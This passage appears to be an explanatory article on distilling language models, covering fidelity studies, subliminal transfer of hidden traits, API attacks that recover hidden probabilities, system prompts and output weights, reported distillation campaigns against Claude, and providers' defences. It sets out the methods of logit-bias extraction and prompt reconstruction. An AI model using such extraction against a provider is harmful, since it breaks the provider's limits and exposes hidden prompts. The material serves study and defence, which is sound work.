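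Some interfaces offer partial ways round this. Greedy output shows the teacher's top choice at each position along that output, and sampling repeatedly from a chosen prefix gives an estimate of the next-token distribution there. A copier with only ordinary sampled replies can't compute the first four measures, so it can't verify its copy and has to rely on judges and task scores.

### Students that had the vectors and still didn't match

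Full probability vectors don't guarantee a close copy either. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this with image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, often giving the student the same architecture as its teacher. With a small network for handwritten digits and enough images, student and teacher chose the same label on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%. When the distillation set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have copied the teacher exactly.

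Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failure. Limited capacity couldn't explain it, since the student could have represented the teacher perfectly. They found similar results with another architecture, a larger image collection and a text classification task.

More varied data helped only a little. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, cropping and flipping the images gave 84.5% agreement with the teacher at a temperature of 4. The best of many other ways of altering the images gave 86%, and using images the teacher had never trained on did no better.

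The students often disagreed with the teacher even on the images they had trained on, which suggests that optimisation was the problem. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% agreement on its training set after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000. To check that a better solution was reachable, the researchers started the student from a mixture of random weights and the trained teacher's weights. The student still matched the teacher poorly when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but it reached nearly 100% agreement at 37.5%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training didn't help.

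In one control experiment, students learned from a different, independent teacher. They often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Agreement alone therefore doesn't prove copying, because two good models will agree on easy cases anyway.

These results are from 2021, and the networks mostly started from random weights and made hundreds of passes over small image datasets. Language-model students usually start from pre-training, so the percentages don't apply to them. Later work also supports treating fidelity and performance as separate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement was always below 100%, though on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation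 between agreement and task performance, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

### Vectors against text, measured by acceptance

A draft model is useful only when the large model accepts its tokens, so developers of draft models have compared the two kinds of training on something close to pure fidelity to the teacher. *Training Domain Draft Models for Speculative Decoding* (2025) trained small models to draft for larger ones in specialised fields such as biology. Training on text alone worked fairly well, with 4,000 samples raising the acceptance rate of a 1-billion-parameter draft model by 25.4% when the target was a 70-billion-parameter biomedical Llama model. Training on the target's probabilities with forward KL generally did better. According to *Directly Maximizing On-policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding*, other researchers have typically found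 the same.

Acceptance rate is better evidence of copying than a benchmark score, because a draft model can't raise it by being more capable than its target. But the evidence covers fairly narrow domains, and a draft model has to predict only a few tokens ahead before the large model corrects it.

### Style without the knowledge

In 2023, many developers claimed that small open models trained on ChatGPT's text had nearly caught up with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with GPT-2 and LLaMA students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The broad training set contained up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% as equal or better.

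Benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training on the broad set, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data didn't improve the knowledge, coding or general benchmark scores, but a larger base model did.

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared each student's reply with one from ChatGPT. They also compared a second ChatGPT reply with the first, to show how similar a perfect copy's replies would be.

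| Similarity to a ChatGPT reply | LLaMA before imitation | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the students copied ChatGPT's style closely, and raters without expert knowledge assumed that confident, well-organised answers were correct. The students also learned from ChatGPT to avoid toxic text.

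In one experiment, Gudibande and colleagues showed that training on a teacher's text can transfer ability, although their paper is sometimes read as proof that it can't. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT. None of their students had access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so the experiments can't show whether broad imitation failed because that access was missing.

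Student models trained to reason have since made the broad conclusion hard to defend. DeepSeek-R1's students learned to solve hard problems from text alone, although they had stronger base models and trained on filtered worked solutions. Their success fits Gudibande and colleagues' findings about base models and targeted data better than it fits the paper's title.

Ordinary training on a teacher's replies can still improve a student very little. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as teacher and compared students trained with and without its probabilities, a comparison missing from the GAD and SODA experiments. The student averaged about 15.6% on four benchmarks before training and 17.3% after ordinary training on teacher text. On-policy distillation with teacher probabilities raised the average to 32.8%. A text-only method that rewarded the student's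 own attempts, using a rubric of 4 to 12 items and four teacher replies per prompt, reached 45.9%.

How a trainer used the text affected task performance more than whether the teacher's probabilities were available. But good answers score well on a rubric whether or not the teacher would have written them, so the student with the best score could easily be further from the teacher's distribution than the one at 32.8%.

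### Whether a judge can tell them apart

Students trained on a teacher's sampled text are commonly tested for semantic similarity to the teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) proposes a stricter test, borrowed from cryptography. Either the teacher or the student, chosen by a hidden coin flip, answers a judge's prompts, and the judge guesses which one answered. The judge's advantage is the distance of its accuracy from 50%. A student passes at level ε if no judge in a stated class, limited to q prompts and an amount t of computation, has an advantage above ε on a stated distribution of prompts.

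Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, including coding, summarising, ambiguous requests and safety-sensitive questions. He used LoRA to train each student on its teacher's replies to 4,000 of the prompts, then tested it on the other 1,000. One pair had a Qwen2.5 teacher with 3 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion, and the other had a Llama 3.2 teacher with 3 billion and a student with 1 billion.

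| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity to the teacher | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Accuracy of a DistilBERT judge | 77.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy of a RoBERTa judge | 58.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 49.9% |

Hasan trained two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to recognise each student's replies. After distillation, RoBERTa did no better than chance on the Llama pair, while DistilBERT still did slightly better, so whether a student passes this test can depend on which model is used to recognise its replies.

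In a further test on the Qwen pair, a Llama model judged which of two replies to a prompt came from the teacher. Hasan ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies, and kept only the cases where the judge picked the same reply both times. Its accuracy on these fell from 65.8% before distillation to 58.1% after, so its advantage over chance fell from 0.158 to 0.081. However, the judge was consistent on only 53% of prompts after distillation, and random guessing would be consistent on 50%. Each inconsistent pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, so counting every prompt lowers the accuracy to 54%. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, technical questions, coding and prompts with typos or paraphrases.

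This doesn't show that the copies were nearly perfect. The judges were small models and were given one prompt at a time, whereas the definition allows many. If DistilBERT's errors on the Qwen pair were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 101 replies would identify the model about 98% of the time. The teachers' replies were also sampled at low temperature, so the test gives little evidence about their full distributions.

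Training on more teacher replies brought the Qwen student only slightly closer to the teacher. Going from 500 replies to 4,000 raised its semantic similarity from 0.834 to 0.863, and its agreement with the teacher on when to refuse from 86.1% to 87.6%. Picking prompts where student and teacher disagreed most worked no better than picking at random within categories. Hasan didn't train a student on the teachers' probability vectors, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining difference that would have removed.

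### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also copy traits of the teacher that nobody can see in the training text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher instructed to love cats continues sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences, which never mention cats, may then name cats when asked for its favourite animal. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning, and it is most consistent when both models come from the same base model.

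*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a theorem that if teacher and student share a starting point, one small enough gradient step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified case with squared error shows why. Let δ be the small parameter change that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, and a gradient step to reduce that difference moves the student along JᵀJδ. The inner product of this step with δ is ‖Jδ‖², which is never negative, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. Tokens sampled at temperature 1 have the same average gradient as full probability vectors, so text can carry the trait too.

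The theorem doesn't give the strength of the effect or cover different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested both with small open models and preferences for particular animals. They counted a transfer when a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. When students were trained on number sequences from a teacher built on the same Pythia model, 97% passed, with a median gain over matched controls of 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, was similarly weak. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language.

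Some of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

They also ran on-policy distillation, using the teacher's probabilities on student-written text that contained no animal words. Substantial transfer took fewer training steps than with sampled numbers, and it occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But probability vectors can reveal a preference directly, since a teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" more probability even where the word doesn't appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a top-10 loss, transfer fell sharply. A little remained between copies of the same model, and almost none occurred from a 160-million-parameter Pythia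 model to one of 410 million.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism of subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction in its internal activations that reproduces the teacher's bias. It reports subliminal learning only with low-rank methods such as LoRA, and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes a similar claim. But Tang and colleagues also observed subliminal learning when they updated all of a Pythia model's weights.

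The risk of passing on a hidden trait is greatest when a developer distils one version of a model into another. Someone copying a closed model usually starts from a different base model, and number sequences passed on little between different bases. Ordinary prose may pass on more. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. A benchmark or similarity score would not reveal such a trait unless the tester happened to ask about it.

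## What commercial interfaces reveal, and what copiers do with it

Someone without the teacher's weights can train only on what its interface returns. In 2023, a typical commercial interface returned text and, on request, the five largest logprobs at each position. Researchers soon showed that a determined caller could recover nearly all of the probabilities omitted by this top-k truncation. Providers have since restricted access first to probabilities, then to the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and most recently to some ways of editing a conversation.

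### Full vectors from short lists

Many interfaces let the caller add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Callers use this to make particular words more or less likely. Because the caller knows the size of the bias, its effect on the output reveals something about the token's original logit, even if the token is too improbable to appear on any list of top tokens.

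*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a caller could use this principle to recover the full next-token distribution, even from an interface that returned text and no logprobs. The number of queries is the vocabulary size multiplied by the bits of precision wanted, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at 16 bits takes 1.6 million queries for one distribution. This count hardly depends on how rare the tokens are, whereas plain resampling took about 5 × 10¹⁵ draws in the earlier example with logits between −10 and 10.

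Companies often place hidden instructions before a customer's words. Morris and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct such prompts from a single next-token distribution. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the network recovered 23% of the prompts exactly. A network that worked from the model's generated text recovered none exactly, although it got many of the words right.

Much of this information is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In another test, Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages, then compared the model's next-token distributions before and after the swap. Later in the passage, the KL divergence between the two distributions could fall almost to zero while the probabilities of unlikely tokens still differed. A company whose product depends on a hidden prompt therefore has a reason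 to withhold logprobs even if it isn't worried about distillation.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the same combination of biases and short lists to recover some of a model's weights. The final layer turns a hidden vector of d numbers into a logit for every token, so the logit vectors from different prompts all lie in a d-dimensional space. With enough of these vectors, linear algebra can recover d and the output matrix, though the matrix is recovered only up to a change of coordinates that the outputs cannot determine. The method found d to within one on five of six open models. On the sixth, a small GPT-2, it found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

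For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole output matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions, d, were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. Finding d for gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make such attacks harder or more expensive.

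The output matrix is only a small part of a model and can't generate the teacher's text on its own. It would let a copier calculate a teacher's tail from d + 1 logprobs, but babbage would require 2,049 and interfaces returned about five. The full vectors were the more serious leak for distillation. Even these would have been slow to collect, at 1.6 million queries each, so the attacks served more as evidence that hidden probabilities could be recovered than as a practical way to train a student.

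### What OpenAI's GPT-5 models return

Developers have given conflicting accounts of whether the GPT-5 models return logprobs. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini reports having to stop requesting logprobs. Another developer replies that no OpenAI reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer) has offered them since o1-preview. But developers in a second thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, obtained logprobs from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4.

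Both accounts are right because they describe different models and settings. The successful tests had reasoning switched off, which makes the model answer directly. The original GPT-5 models returned an error message stating that reasoning models don't support logprobs.

The table shows what developers found in spring 2026. It also includes Anthropic's Claude models as of December 2026 and, for comparison, models whose weights anyone can download. The right-hand column uses the levels of access defined at the start.

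| Model | What the caller gets | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5 series, GPT-5.3 chat | Text | Text alone |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | Text, the logprob of each emitted token, and at least the top five tokens | Logprobs on the teacher's output |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning off | The same, but only the top token; requests for more failed | Logprobs on the teacher's output |
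| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Only the top token in one test, the top 20 in a later one | Logprobs on the teacher's output |
| Claude | Text, with a summary of the reasoning | Text alone |
| Downloadable models | Anything the caller chooses to compute | Full vectors |

The failures look more like faults than policy. OpenAI normally gives a reason when it refuses a request for logprobs, but the failed requests in these tests returned a general server error. GPT-5.4 began returning 20 tokens while GPT-5.4 mini still failed on the same request. One developer complained that OpenAI should either return logprobs or say that it doesn't allow them. A copier or an auditor who relied on these token lists could lose them without notice.

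A copier with enough hardware can run a downloadable model and compute its full next-token probabilities, so a host's limits on logprobs don't protect the model. The limits matter only to customers who can't afford to run it themselves.

### What one logprob per token adds

Even without alternatives, a logprob for each emitted token lets a copier fix one of the main problems with training on text. In the running example, the student's probability for "fox" is already too high, and ordinary training on a sampled "fox" raises it further.

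Suppose the interface also reports that "fox" had probability 0.20. The copier can then compare two-way distributions. The teacher gives 0.20 to "fox" and 0.80 to everything else, while the student gives 0.25 and 0.75. The derivative of the forward KL between these with respect to the student's logit for "fox" is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, the same as with the full vector. Training lowers "fox" and raises the other words together. This corrects "cat" in the right direction but also raises "dog" and "rabbit", which the student already overrates. The teacher will sometimes write those words too, and training on their logprobs will then correct the student's probabilities for them.

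This is the ghost-token repair applied to a list of one randomly drawn token. The update is zero whenever the student and teacher give the emitted token the same probability, so the sampling noise fades as the student improves, unlike with bare tokens. The calculation covers only single positions and doesn't show how well a whole network would train, but it suggests that going from no logprobs to one per token may matter more than going from one to five.

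Emitted-token logprobs also let a copier check how closely the student matches the teacher. If the teacher samples at temperature 1, the copier can subtract the student's logprob from the teacher's for each token the teacher emits. The average of these differences estimates the forward KL per token.

Both uses depend on the interface sampling from the model's own distribution and reporting true logprobs, and some developers doubt that OpenAI's does. One writes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that earlier GPT-5 models forced nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.98 and rejected any other value. Newer models let users change the threshold and the temperature, but the developer couldn't tell whether doing so has any effect. If the 0.98 threshold still applies, the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 2% of the probability, never appear, however much text a copier collects.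 A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI calculates the reported logprobs separately, hiding special tokens and masking the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20. OpenAI has confirmed neither claim in these threads.

The logprobs are also available only when reasoning is switched off. A copier who uses them learns how the model answers without reasoning, which is probably the behaviour competitors least want to copy.

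### Replacing a missing vector with repeated calls

A copier who gets only text can still estimate a next-token distribution by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. Estimating a probability p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100(1 − p)/p calls. In the running example, that is 39 calls for "cat", 400 for "fox", about 1,570 for "dog" and 4,900 for "rabbit". The same calls can be used for all four words, so about 5,000 are enough to estimate all four probabilities. A token with probability 0.0001 would need about a million.

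Training may not require that much precision, since 50 draws per position were enough for the student models trained by Anshumann and colleagues. But to get even 50 draws at a position after the first token of a reply, a caller needs an interface that lets them specify the reply's preceding tokens.

Ordinary generation costs far less per token, since one call can return a reply of several hundred tokens. The copier therefore has to choose between a better target at a few positions and a noisier one at many more.

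### What copiers are said to have taken

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not describe any use of next-token probabilities.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
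| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Resampling makes no sense on this scale, even for a copier that can make millions of calls. At 5,000 calls per distribution, 16 million exchanges would have yielded estimates of about 3,200 next-token distributions, enough to cover roughly 2,400 words of English. At 50 calls per distribution, they would have covered 320,000 tokens. If each exchange instead returned a 500-token reply, the copiers would have collected 8 billion tokens of training text.

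Copiers used the exchanges for more than one kind of training. According to Anthropic, they collected replies to train on directly, which is sequence-level distillation, and generated tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model. Grading lets a teacher that returns only text give feedback on text the student wrote, as the discriminator in GAD was meant to do. DeepSeek's exchanges may therefore be more valuable than their small number suggests, especially since a rubric-based method beat on-policy distillation with teacher probabilities in the Qwen3 comparison described earlier.

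DeepSeek also asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. Such explanations can be good training text, but they don't necessarily describe how the model reached the answer. A student model trained on them may learn to solve problems without becoming a faithful copy of Claude.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the February figures. Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude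 and trained on the replies. If so, they had a cheap source of realistic prompts, which are useful because a student learns little about one kind of text from teacher output on another.

These figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Only one distillation case involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. The copiers otherwise distilled its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

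All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic says it identified the three laboratories in its February account from IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms. These are reasonable kinds of evidence, but Anthropic has described the records without publishing them. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, notes that Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of coordinated copying in February, which makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its traffic.

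Some of the dispute is about permission, because authorised and adversarial distillation use the same training method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, distinguishes between the two, and Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

It is harder to establish how much the exchanges improved the copiers' models. The volume was large enough to matter, since DeepSeek trained its R1 students on only 800,000 samples and MiniMax allegedly took 16 times as many exchanges. But DeepSeek's samples were complete solutions that it had filtered, whereas an exchange with a coding agent may be one small step in a task. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. In a July 2026 commentary,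 Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. A convincing answer would require a laboratory to train the same model with and without Claude's replies, and only the accused laboratories could do that.

### Hidden reasoning and locked conversations

As reasoning models became more capable, the most valuable text was often the reasoning before the answer. The R1 students learned from worked solutions, which give a student far more to imitate than final answers alone. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic's view that transcripts of Claude's reasoning are the most valuable data for distillers.

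Providers have therefore hidden their models' reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show it by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives fear of distillation as the likely reason for Google's change. McCanna, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude's interface returns a summary and that the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. A student trained on summaries would mostly learn to write summaries. It could still learn the general plan of a solution, but not the intermediate steps, false starts and corrections that make up most of the reasoning.

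Claude's interface also returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". In a conversation with several turns, the caller's software sends these blocks back each time, so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning while the caller still cannot read it. Distillers have obtained some hidden reasoning anyway by manipulating conversations.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response. The interface now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that preceded it when Claude produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails by default. Developers can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, in which case Claude answers without seeing that reasoning.

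Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created from 31 August 2026 onwards, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. For these accounts, the rule covers Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. On some of these models, a second rule lets only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, reuse it. This makes it harder for a copier to continue saved conversations after Anthropic bans an account.

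These rules restrict a different kind of access than the limits on logprobs do. By editing earlier turns, a caller can choose the situation the teacher responds to, and chosen prefixes can make it feasible to learn some teachers that can't feasibly be learned from ordinary samples. The new check only partly prevents this. A caller can no longer change earlier messages while keeping the hidden reasoning that went with them, but a caller who drops the thinking blocks can still change what Claude said earlier and get a continuation. That visible continuation may be enough for a copier who wants corrections to a student's work, as in the web-agent experiments.

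Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports more specifically that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure doesn't show an equal drop in the ordinary text that copiers collect, which the interface still returns to every customer. A laboratory could lose nearly all of its access to Claude's reasoning and still train on millions of finished replies.

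The measure also includes only the extraction that Anthropic detects, so the later total would miss a copier who has found a new method. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the result rests on internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will hold. The estimate ranges from a tenth of the former amount to a hundredth, which suggests that the company isn't certain how much still gets through.

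Other measures make copying more expensive. Anthropic screens requests with a two-stage classifier and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September 2026, it has also charged for some requests that its filters block. According to Clubic, the company gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic in the process. Its willingness to lose that revenue is some evidence that it considers the copying commercially harmful.

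### What auditors and customers lose

The customer who moved to GPT-5 mini had been using logprobs to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents. Without logprobs, a customer can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, but this multiplies the cost. The customer can also ask the model how confident it is, but stated confidence is a different measure from token probabilities.

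When a provider withholds logprobs, auditors lose an easy way to detect unannounced changes to a model. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "cat" in the running example from 0.72 to 0.70, which lowers its logprob by 0.028. Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, but if that variation is smaller than 0.028, a few requests before and after the update would reveal the change. An auditor who can only count sampled words would need about 8,000 samples before the update and 8,000 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 0.72 to 0.62 would still take about 340 samples on each side.

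Tests like this use one prefix, but a real auditor would watch many, which makes logprobs even more useful. A small change in the weights slightly shifts the probabilities at almost every prefix but may change the most probable token at hardly any, so an auditor who compares greedy replies could easily see identical text from two different models.

Some of the information that providers now hide would be useful to auditors. For example, a customer could use the method of Carlini and colleagues, which finds a model's width, to check whether a provider had quietly substituted a smaller model. But a copier can send the same queries, and the provider can't tell from a request whether it comes from an auditor or a copier.

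Hiding the reasoning also makes a model's actions harder to audit. McCanna warns that companies shouldn't promise an audit trail based on Claude's displayed thinking, because it is a summary of the reasoning that drove the model's actions. An investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a file would be reading that summary instead of the original reasoning.

The rules on editing conversations also affect the many ordinary programs that shorten long conversations by rewriting earlier turns, insert reminders partway through, or change the available tools. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these functions and advises developers to adapt their programs, because dropping thinking blocks can make replies much longer and so more expensive.

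Filters also block legitimate requests. Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that could still mean blocking up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The errors probably affect mainly people whose work resembles distillation. A Russian news item, *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026), reports a complaint from Jiahao Shao, a doctoral student in Hong Kong. He says he generated training examples with an open model and used Claude only to manage the process, but Anthropic's system ended his sessions and moved him to an older model. Anthropic hadn't commented, and nobody has confirmed his account.

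Whether withholding logprobs is worth these drawbacks depends on what copiers would do with the logprobs. The campaigns that Anthropic describes took text, so hiding probabilities did nothing to stop them. But the interface they targeted offered little else, so their use of text isn't evidence that copiers wouldn't want logprobs. One logprob per emitted token would cost a copier almost nothing extra to collect and would remove much of the noise from training.

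A provider could make logprobs less useful to copiers by returning them for only the first few tokens of each reply. That would be enough for an auditor who watches for changes at fixed prefixes, but of little use for training on long answers. It would also be less useful for confidence scoring than for auditing, because the important words may come late in the reply. The provider could instead give logprobs only to approved auditors, much as Anthropic already gives full reasoning to some enterprise customers. The provider would then decide who may check its models, and customers who only want to know whether to trust an answer would still not get logprobs.
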